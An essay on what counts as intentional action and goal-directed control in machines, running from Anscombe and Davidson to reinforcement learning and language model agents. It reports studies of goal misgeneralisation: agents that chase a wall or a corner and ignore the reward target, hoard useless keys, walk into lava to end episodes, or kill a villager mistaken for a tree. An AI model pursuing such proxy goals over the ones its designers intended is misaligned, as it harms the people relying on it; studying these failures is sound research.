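# Intentional action in artificial agents and the criteria for goal-directed control

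## What intentional action is and which machines are in question

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, so that the question "what for?" has an answer. Most of what philosophers know about it comes from studying adult humans. Engineers build machines that keep pursuing a target, work around obstacles and organize their other processes around a task. It is unclear whether any of this amounts to acting on purpose.

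A thermostat, a robot and a person can each produce a result and make up for disturbances. The thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than a set temperature, and the heating runs longer if someone opens a window. The robot drives down a corridor, finds an empty drinks can on a desk, grips it and brings it back, going round a chair if someone has left one in the way. The person can do all of this too, but can also say what the can was for, may have decided to fetch it the night before, and would have turned back on hearing that a colleague had already thrown it out. The thermostat has none of these further abilities, and the robot may have some of them, depending on what its builders put into it.

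### Three uses of "intention"

Much of the modern debate stems from Anscombe's short book *Intention* (1957), which begins by separating three uses of the word. A person can intend to fetch the can tomorrow, which is an intention for the future. They can walk down the corridor with the intention of fetching it. And they can walk intentionally, rather than stumble forward after a push.

One use of "intention" can apply where another does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. This person has an intention but has not yet acted on it. People also wave an arm intentionally without planning to beforehand, and they hum or doodle intentionally with no further purpose. Evidence that one use applies to a machine is therefore weak evidence that the others do. A program with tomorrow's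 deliveries in its schedule has something resembling an intention for the future, even while idle. A robot that only reacts from moment to moment could at best have the kind of intention that goes with present action.

Philosophers disagree about which use of "intention" explains the rest. Most treat intention as a mental state of being set on doing something, as distinct from merely wanting or expecting it, and hold that acting intentionally is, roughly, carrying out an intention. Some followers of Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, think that to intend something is already to be under way with it, however little has happened so far. This view has difficulty with a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has turned down the wrong street. He is no longer on the way to doing so, since it has become impossible, yet his steps are still aimed at it, and it is hard to say how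 without mentioning an intention in him. In a machine, one would look for an internal state with a certain role on the majority view, and on Thompson's for an order in its unfolding behaviour, where the earlier steps happen for the sake of the later ones.

### Anscombe's question and Davidson's causes

For Anscombe, actions are intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to them, the sense "in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". Someone who knocks a cup off a table and explains "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" has given only a cause. "He killed my father", as an answer to "Why did you kill him?", gives a reason, even though it too mentions something in the past. Anscombe conceded that explaining this sense of "why?" is the same task as explaining "reason for acting", so she instead collected answers that show the question doesn't apply.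 These include "I was not aware I was doing that" and the reply that the movement was involuntary. "For no particular reason" is not one of them, so doodling counts as intentional, though Anscombe added that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. *Anscombe's Intention*, from the University of Notre Dame, reprints a passage in which a man saws a plank that happens to be oak and to belong to Smith. If he knows that he is sawing a plank but knows neither of the other facts, his action is intentional only as plank-sawing. Another man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is working a pump, that he is pumping to fill the cistern of a house, and that the water is poisoned because he means to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a further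 description under which he acts intentionally, and together the answers set out his means and ends in order. The pump also clicks in a noticeable rhythm, but if he has not noticed it, he is not making that rhythm intentionally.

The question "Why did the heating come on?" can be answered with a cause, such as a drop in temperature. "To get the can" sounds like a reason for a robot to go down the corridor, but the engineer who wrote the control program certainly had a reason, and the answer may only be reporting that. To show that the reason is the robot's, someone would have to show that the order of means and ends belongs to the robot's own activity. The robot would not have to speak, because Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions too. She also thought that human agents know what they are doing without observing themselves, which she called practical knowledge.

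The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out the main alternative in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which located the reason for an action in the agent's psychology. Ferrero explains in *Intention* that a "primary reason" consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which may be anything from an urge to a sense of duty, and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. Someone who wants light in the room and believes that flipping the switch will provide it has a primary reason to flip the switch. If the light also warns a prowler outside, the agent has warned the prowler unintentionally, because neither the want nor the belief was about the prowler.

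Davidson's second claim was that the primary reason must cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson held that only causation could account for the difference, since the haircut pair caused the trip and the soda pair did not. Those who reject causal theories have offered other accounts, for instance that Larry would have gone even if there had been no soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair. In a machine, an engineer can often test for this difference by removing one of two stored goals and seeing whether the robot still sets out.

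Davidson at first thought that wants and beliefs were enough and that "intention" did not name a separate mental state. He changed his mind because of the example of the unopened book. Later versions of the theory, such as Michael Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans, give intention a role that desire cannot fill. They also require the cause to work in the right way, to exclude deviant causal chains, in which an intention produces the intended result by accident.

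This line of work led to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, on which a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory doesn't require a biological body or an evolutionary history, so a machine could qualify, but someone would still have to show that a given internal state is a belief or a desire. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such states, which would exclude cats but not necessarily language models. Daniel Dennett is far more permissive, holding that attributing beliefs and desires is appropriate whenever it yields successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really represent the outcomes and facts in question.

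### Behaviour, minimal agency and goal-directed control

Several kinds of activity fall between a thermostat switching on and a person running an errand. Mere behaviour is anything a system does, including a reflex. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues applied their term "minimal agency" to any unified system, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They had in mind organisms as simple as bacteria, whose norm is staying alive and which need no mental picture of a goal. Under goal-directed control, which is more specific, a system chooses an action because of the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value. Under habitual control, a system repeats an action because it brought reward before in similar circumstances, whatever its outcome is worth now.

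Apparently purposeful behaviour varies widely among animals. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times. O’Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019) describes a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches, lies down in the sun and watches for the dog to leave. The cat's behaviour changes with the likely outcome of the pursuit. O’Brien stipulates that this cat does not treat the dog as a reason for anything or compare options, whereas a child who reaches for an apple, realises that it is a friend's and decides to leave it does both. O’Brien is inclined to call both the cat and the child intentional agents, and to treat the child's abilities as the mark of a narrower group. Philosophers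 who tie intentional action to practical reasoning would not count the cat as an intentional agent.

Machines do not fit a ladder of agency in which each kind depends on the one below. Barandiaran and colleagues treated metabolic self-maintenance as a requirement for even minimal agency, and concluded that artificial systems had not reached it. If they are right, a robot might choose its actions by their expected outcomes and still lack the minimal agency that every bacterium has.

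Philosophers also disagree about where to begin. On the view that Anscombe and Davidson shared, intentional action comes first, and other actions count as actions because of their connection to it. A man who jumps back from a car and bumps into the person behind him has performed an action, since the bump was also a jump and he jumped intentionally. If he bumps into someone during a dizzy spell, he has not acted. Critics reply that this view leaves too much out. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its article on action, a cat pouncing, a bird building a nest and an infant reaching for a toy all behave purposefully, but they may not act intentionally if that requires reasons and practical reasoning. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that anyone who starts from the human case will struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms. John Hyman, whose theory is the subject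 of *On Action and Integration* (2025), starts from a much less demanding definition, on which an action is a substance's causing of a change, and a human action is one that results from the cognitive and motor systems working together.

Defenders of the standard theory can answer that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for others. That seems fair. A robot may do much more than a thermostat without ever acting intentionally, so showing that it does more does not show that it acts intentionally.

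### What AI researchers mean by "agent"

In AI, the word "agent" has a much less demanding meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, apply it to anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A rational agent selects, for every possible sequence of percepts, the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given those percepts and any built-in knowledge.

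Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its only rule is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. Under a measure that awards a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, this agent is rational. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the same agent, unchanged, does badly because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. Its rationality therefore depends on a measure that the designer picks, and the agent can do well by that measure without representing it or any outcome.

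Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent, though to little purpose. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions then in use and observed that every program qualifies if sensing and acting are read loosely. Under their stricter definition, an agent is part of an environment, keeps sensing and changing it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and affects what it later senses. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output does not normally change its later input, but they admitted that it includes a thermostat. In writing "its own agenda", they assume the point at issue here, because they count goals that a designer has put in as the system's own.

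"Agent" also commonly means someone who acts in another person's place with their permission. A program that books flights for its user is an agent in that sense, whether or not it does anything on purpose.

### The three kinds of machine

Some robots run on built-in control programs, with rules that engineers write to connect sensors to motors. Some of these programs also include explicit goals and a planner. Herbert, a can-collecting robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, had a layered design in which each layer sensed and acted to perform its own task. Franklin and Graesser regard each layer as an agent. "Fetch the can" is a very good description of what Herbert did, but it does not follow that any part of Herbert represented that outcome.

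Reinforcement learning (RL) systems acquire their behaviour through training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a repeated cycle in which the system observes the current state, chooses and performs an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The system's policy, usually written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the system can expect over the long run. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto give the example of a recycling robot whose battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and a robot that runs flat needs rescuing, which counts as a bad result. A policy for this robot is a small table of probabilities,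 with one row for each battery level.

An RL system can learn such a policy directly from experience, which is called model-free learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model-based alternative, in which the system learns a model of what its actions lead to and uses it to plan. In both cases the reward is part of the training set-up, and the finished policy can run without it. A reward for cans therefore does not by itself show that the trained robot has cans as its goal.

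Language model agents are the newest of the three. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or fragment of a word. Vocabularies range from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers can therefore train language models with RL as well, often using a second model to score whole responses.

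To turn such a model into an agent, developers run it in a loop. A surrounding program supplies a task and a list of tools, such as web search or a way of running code. When the model's output requests a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Stored notes can serve as memory when the work involves more text than the model can take in at once. An "action" in these systems can be either a single token or a tool call, and the question of whether the agent deleted a file on purpose is about the tool call. Unlike Herbert or the recycling robot, the agent can also reply when someone asks it Anscombe's question, though the reply may have little to do with what produced the deletion.

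Whether any of these machines acts intentionally depends on several abilities that one system may have and another lack: having a goal, attending to a target, choosing means by their outcomes, planning ahead, committing to a plan, guiding an action while it is under way, and knowing what one is doing. It also depends on whether all of these abilities belong to a single agent.

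## What makes an internal state a goal

A thermostat works in a loop. Someone sets a target temperature, called the set point, of say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room at 18 °C, and the device subtracts this from the set point to get an error of 2 degrees. Because the error is positive, the heating comes on. The room warms up and the error shrinks, and when it reaches zero the heating goes off. An open window produces a new error by cooling the room, so the device doesn't need to detect windows. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction works against the error.

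*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition, and as "teleological" if the remaining distance from that condition controls it. A torpedo homing in on a ship is moving towards a final condition, but the hands of a clock are not, even though the clock's designer had a purpose. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

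The proposal explains how behaviour can aim at a future outcome without that outcome causing it, since the torpedo's present error makes it turn. It also explains how a machine that chases a moving light can fail. The machine may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, overshoot further the other way and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum make very similar movements when they lift a glass of water, and suggested that the cerebellum controls this kind of feedback.

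Many people find the proposal by Rosenblueth and colleagues too generous, because it counts a thermostat as goal-directed. The thermostat's set point is the position of a dial, and saying that the device is trying to keep the room warm adds nothing to a description of the loop. The proposal is also too strict. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that attaining a goal requires "signals from the goal" at some point. A target such as a ship gives off signals, but a searcher may receive none. Someone can spend an afternoon looking for keys that fell down a drain last week, and a robot can search an office for drinks cans when there are none. In these cases, the searcher must contain something that represents the outcome.

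### Learning, prediction and flexible means

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an internal state governs behaviour in the right way only if it gained its control through learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out the conditions: the system has a state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, it learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a young bird pecks at all sorts of things. Red pellets put its visual system into a characteristic state, and pecking at them brings food. After a while that state leads directly to pecking, because it indicated red pellets. For Dretske, the state now amounts to the bird's thinking that there are red pellets in front of it, and the pecking is an action.

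A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but the manufacturer made the connection. Dretske's other example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. In that case, evolution made the connection. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when design and evolution can fit a state to its circumstances just as well. Butlin admits that it is a weak answer to say that thermostats and plants would count as agents if learning were not required.

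Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent has to own the mechanism behind its behaviour and comes to own it by learning. In Räz's example, a small program plays a game against an attacker, who shows an arrow before each move to the left or right. The program starts with no link between arrows and moves, and rewards for blocking the attacker gradually build one, so that control passes from the designers to the program. This seems right about the link between the arrow and the move, but it is less convincing about what the move is for, because the designers decided that blocking would earn a reward. Dretske's conditions have a similar gap, because they describe a state that indicates how things are, whereas a goal concerns how things are to be.

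Dennett's criterion for having goals does not depend on a system's history. We can predict a chess program's next move much faster by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move than by working from its code or the physics of its chips. Dennett called making such assumptions the intentional stance, and he held that a system has goals if the stance reliably predicts its behavior. He was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple case and saw no sharp line between it and more complicated systems, though for a thermostat the stance has no advantage over knowing the set point.

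This test is easy to apply because it doesn't require looking inside the agent, but it can miss a goal that the agent has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid may fail to reach its goal because it is wrong about the layout. Each step makes sense given what the agent takes the layout to be, but someone who sees only the route might conclude that the agent has no goal.

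Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a directive state, an internal state that shapes what a system does, represents an outcome. Ward argues that the state must be able to help bring about the outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. On a smaller scale, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead to grasping with different fingers, depending on the object and where the hand starts. Saying that these states represent the outcome explains why the result stays the same while the movements vary.

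The heart fails this test because it can distribute nutrients only by contracting. The Watt governor also fails, because its spinning arms can regulate a steam engine only by moving a valve through one set of linkages. The alternative behaviours need only be possible, so a state that has always produced the same grip still passes if it would have produced another after the loss of a finger. Ward adds that the state's contribution must be specific to the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep us balanced while we throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they also keep us balanced during nearly everything else we do.

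An ordinary thermostat is presumably excluded, like the governor. A set point connected to both a heater and an air conditioner is harder to exclude, since the same setting leads to heating on one day and cooling on another. Ward discusses a related problem. If a heart beating 80 times a minute is behaving differently from one beating 90 times a minute, then even the heart has several ways of doing its job, and nearly every directive state is a representation. The purposes of the explanation could determine which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation depends on what someone wants to explain. Alternatively, two behaviours could count as different only if the mechanism that receives the signal treats them differently, but Ward concedes that this may be circular. The test is probably better for comparing systems than for deciding which states are representations. For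 example, an intention to get an ingredient has vastly more routes to its outcome than a set point with two appliances.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hand-written navigation program with a stored destination will find a new route when a road closes, so it does well on Ward's and Dennett's tests, but it fails Dretske's because it has learned nothing.

### Butlin's case for reinforcement learning

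Butlin accepts that learning is necessary but thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. The counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 trained by supervised learning. AlexNet takes in a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. During training, the procedure compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network to make that label more likely next time. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pandas and, because of that correlation, leads to the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions. Classifying pictures is its function, much as pumping blood is the heart's, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

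Butlin argues that AlexNet is not sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback concerns only the picture it has just seen. In reinforcement learning, each action affects what the system faces next, and the reward may well be zero after a move that proves essential ten steps later. To do well, the system has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get reward.

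Butlin illustrates this with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and opening a door in the second room earns 10 points. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10, and with repetition the estimate for opening it approaches 10. Walking from the first room into the second earns nothing, but its error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for walking rises too. Credit passes backwards along the sequence, and the system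 comes to choose an action because of what the action makes possible.

Butlin holds that this kind of history gives a system goals. We can explain the system's outputs by how they contribute to greater reward over a whole episode, and this explanation applies to the whole system, whereas a function may belong to a part. A system qualifies whether it builds a model and searches it or merely averages the total reward that followed each action over many episodes. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because pulling one lever has no effect on what the others offer later. A planner that received a complete model from its programmer doesn't qualify either, because it has not learned.

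Suppose engineers record what a trained RL system does in every state and use the record as labelled examples to train a second network by supervised learning. The copy may behave exactly like the original, so an obvious objection is that it seems odd for only the original to have goals. Butlin replies that whether an agent has goals depends on its history. The examples are as they are because of each move's value for later reward, but the copy's own learning was never sensitive to that value.

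The reply is consistent, but it implies that two networks could make the same moves, get round the same obstacles and even contain the same numbers, while only one of them had a goal. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Dennett would treat both networks alike, and Ward's test would depend on their internal states. A network's history is irrelevant to predicting what it will do next, apart from the traces that training has left in it. History matters more to Butlin's question, which is whether the network can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

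In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during training their outputs never affect their later inputs. This conclusion doesn't apply to a language model agent also trained with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which on Butlin's account could well have goals. But the account covers only a minimal sense of "goal". It is not meant to explain what it is to have a goal in mind, or to distinguish goal-directed from habitual control, and Butlin left acting for reasons to a later paper.

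### When the acquired goal differs from the reward

If RL gives a system a goal, that goal need not be the reward. Sutton and Barto come close to equating the two in their "reward hypothesis", the view that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. But training scores depend only on behaviour in the situations that come up. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those, the scores will be the same, and the system may end up with either goal.

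Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers made no mistake about the reward. Rewarding the wrong thing is a separate problem, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification.

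Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

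The agent often picks up the coin anyway because it lies on the way, so the raw scores are misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. They also show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

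Either "move right" or "get to the wall" would explain these runs. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept moving right in all of them. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The agent's movement therefore fit the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fit the goal of getting the coin, so it is hard to assign a single goal to such a system.

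One could also doubt that moving right was a goal, since a rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce much the same runs. Langosco and colleagues address this with a formal definition that compares two explanations of a path τ. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device following a fixed rule from observations to actions. The system counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the agent explanation, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). This roughly turns Dennett's idea into a calculation.

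They calculated it only in a small grid world, using paths they had constructed themselves. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was an agent's, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They did not calculate it for CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition requires low reward but gives no threshold.

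The maze experiments in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" are stronger evidence of a goal. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent later went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere, so it reached the same outcome by many routes. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had come to pursue keys whether or not they helped it open chests.

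Small changes in training can prevent much of this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it wherever it was placed.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to remove a wrong goal. If total reward on each level runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one, a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore leave that policy in place. They propose having an adversary choose the levels on which the policy falls furthest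 short of the best achievable result. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. An ideal version of this method rules out the wrong goal. The existing versions they tried were more robust than standard training but sometimes failed.

### Goals inside trained agents

Later experiments have shown how easily an observer can misdescribe what an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. When they offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, even though their training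 runs differed only in the random seed. These networks receive an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent that had learned to detect its target through the green grid tended to go for the green line. It was tracking a signal in that grid rather than "yellow things" or "lines", and chance determined which grid it relied on.

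It can also be unclear whether an agent's goal or its perception has gone wrong. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) describes a Minecraft agent that punched a villager to death after mistaking him for a tree trunk, because he wore brown clothes and was standing still under green leaves. The paper classifies this as goal misgeneralisation. But an agent whose only goal was to collect wood would do the same if it mistook a villager for a tree.

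Critics can be sensitive to much more than the one in CoinRun, which ignored the coin. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements that each earn one point the first time. They then edited saved game states and compared the critic's estimates. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and in 95.61% of cases the critic valued the state with a diamond and an iron pickaxe above the states that lacked one or the other, so it was not responding to the diamond alone. In 82.25% of cases, nearby water added the most value when the character was both thirsty and in poor health.

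The policy picks the moves, and 69.0% of the test episodes ended with the character walking into lava. Arithmetic explains much of this behaviour, which Naderi and colleagues describe in terms of depression and suicide. Losing a point of health subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and regaining it later adds 0.1, which is worth slightly less because of the discount. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. Once few achievements remain in reach and the character is running out of food or water, ending the episode can give a higher return than continuing. The fault lay in the reward, unlike in CoinRun, and adding a 2-point penalty for dying stopped the behaviour and led to more diamonds.

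The most direct evidence of a goal representation comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a layer about halfway through the agent's network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and in 11 of them the activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the fork between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching spot in the maze and past the real cheese. The same kind of edit worked across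 different mazes and routes, which is roughly what Ward's test requires.

This agent had at least two goals, since it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three measures of distance predicted which it would go to with 82.4% accuracy over about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have been involved. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that one system may implement the same goal in several ways, and that the system's surroundings partly determine what the goal is.

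Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but since the channels mark where the cheese is, they could equally be something like beliefs. Editing them may work like turning a signpost, which sends travellers down the wrong road without changing where they want to go. A state would more clearly be a goal if changing it made the agent seek something else while its record of where the cheese was stayed the same.

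## Selecting a target and keeping attention on it

A robot with the goal of collecting drinks cans may find three on the same desk. Its goal doesn't determine which one to grip, and if the robot keeps switching between them, it will collect none. It has to pick one, guide its arm using information about that can, and stay with it long enough to finish. Some researchers call this attention and hold that nothing can act intentionally without it.

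### Wu's selection problem

In *Experts and Deviants*, the philosopher Wayne Wu starts from the number of things an agent could do at any moment. A review of his later book *Movements of the Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a desk with a cup of coffee, a book and a set of keys. If the person at the desk could pick up, push or point at each of these, there are nine possible actions. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because there are many inputs and many responses, and acting means linking one input to one response. The problem remains even if the person can only pick up a cup, since they could also do nothing.

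Once the person is reaching for the cup, the cup's position must determine how far the arm extends, and the position of the keys must not affect it. For Wu, attention is this selection of a target to guide a response. The main support for this view comes from how psychologists run experiments. To get someone to attend to an object, they have the person track, remember or report it, and they take success as evidence of attention. They therefore seem to assume that anyone who selects something in order to perform a task is attending to it.

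Critics offer the counterexample of a guest at a gala who takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter in the middle of a conversation. The guest's vision picks out the glass, but the guest seems to be paying attention to the conversation. Wu replies in a blog post, *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, that the guest did attend to the glass, automatically and without noticing. Our eyes jump to a new place one to three times a second, so our attention shifts up to 10,000 times an hour, and we are aware of almost none of these shifts.

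Intention biases the selection. Wu thinks of an intention as a standing state of the agent, and compares it to the setting of the points on a railway, which determines where a train will go when it arrives. If someone intends to kick a football, the link between seeing the ball and kicking is stronger than the other links. If they decide to kick a pot instead, the link between seeing the pot and kicking becomes stronger. Alfred Yarbus's 1967 eye-tracking study illustrates the effect. Yarbus showed people a painting of a family scene and gave them various tasks. Their eyes lingered on the figures when they had to remember the clothes, on the objects when they had to remember what was in the room, and on the faces when they had to estimate how long the man had been away. The painting was the same each time, so the task must have made the difference. Tasks can have a similar effect on single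 neurons. A visual neuron that receives signals from two objects normally responds with a weighted average of its responses to each, but if one of the objects matters for the task, the neuron can respond as if the other were absent.

Yarbus's subjects did not intend the order or speed of their eye movements. Wu therefore applies the words "controlled" and "automatic" to the features of an action, not to the whole action. A feature is controlled if the agent intended it and the intention helped in the right way to bring it about. Otherwise it is automatic. When someone reaches for a glass, they control which glass they reach for, but the exact rotation of the wrist is automatic, as Wu explains in *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*. A beginner on the violin has to intend each finger's position and the grip on the bow, whereas an expert can just intend the note. So the fact that fixed routines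 control a robot's joints is no evidence that the robot isn't acting intentionally.

Selecting a target is not enough to make an action intentional, because something other than an intention may have caused the selection. Wu imagines a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him. A pedestrian in a brightly coloured fur coat catches the man's eye. Drivers tend to steer towards what they are looking at, and he hits and kills the pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man's attention guided his steering, but the coat had drawn his attention, not his intention to kill, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that emotions can also bias the selection, sometimes against what the person intends.

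Two objections to Wu's account bear on machines. Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, asks whether attention is itself an action. If it is, it presumably requires an earlier act of attention, and so on without end. If it is only a reflex, the agent seems to have no part in what follows. Wu answers that selecting the glass is part of reaching for it, not something the agent does beforehand. This stops the regress, but it makes the agent's contribution depend entirely on the intention.

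The other objection, from *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), is that some intentional actions are causally necessitated, so the agent never had several causally possible alternatives to select from. A robot that runs a deterministic program is always in this position, because its program and sensor readings together allow only one next move. If a selection problem requires alternatives that could have happened, no such robot faces one. It seems better to count as an option anything the robot's machinery would do under different settings. On that reading many robots solve selection problems, and the interesting question is what sets the bias.

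### A robot that could grasp one brick but not two

*Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* (Kopp and Gärdenfors, 2001) describes a robot called R1 that looked purposeful until it had to choose between targets. R1 was an arm above a conveyor belt that carried objects such as Lego bricks towards it. The arm could move left and right, and its gripper could move up and down and turn 90 degrees in either direction. A camera on the arm had a wide view of the belt. A second camera next to the gripper turned with it and could see only a small area.

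Each camera fed its own set of stimulus-response rules, which link a particular kind of input directly to a particular movement. When the wide camera picked up a brick, its system estimated how far the arm was from the brick and moved the arm sideways to reduce the distance. This eventually brought the brick into view of the second camera. Kopp had stored pictures of a brick at various angles in that camera's system, five in one illustration, and paired each with a turn of the wrist. The picture that best matched the camera's view triggered its turn. The gripper then came down until the brick interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, and the fingers closed.

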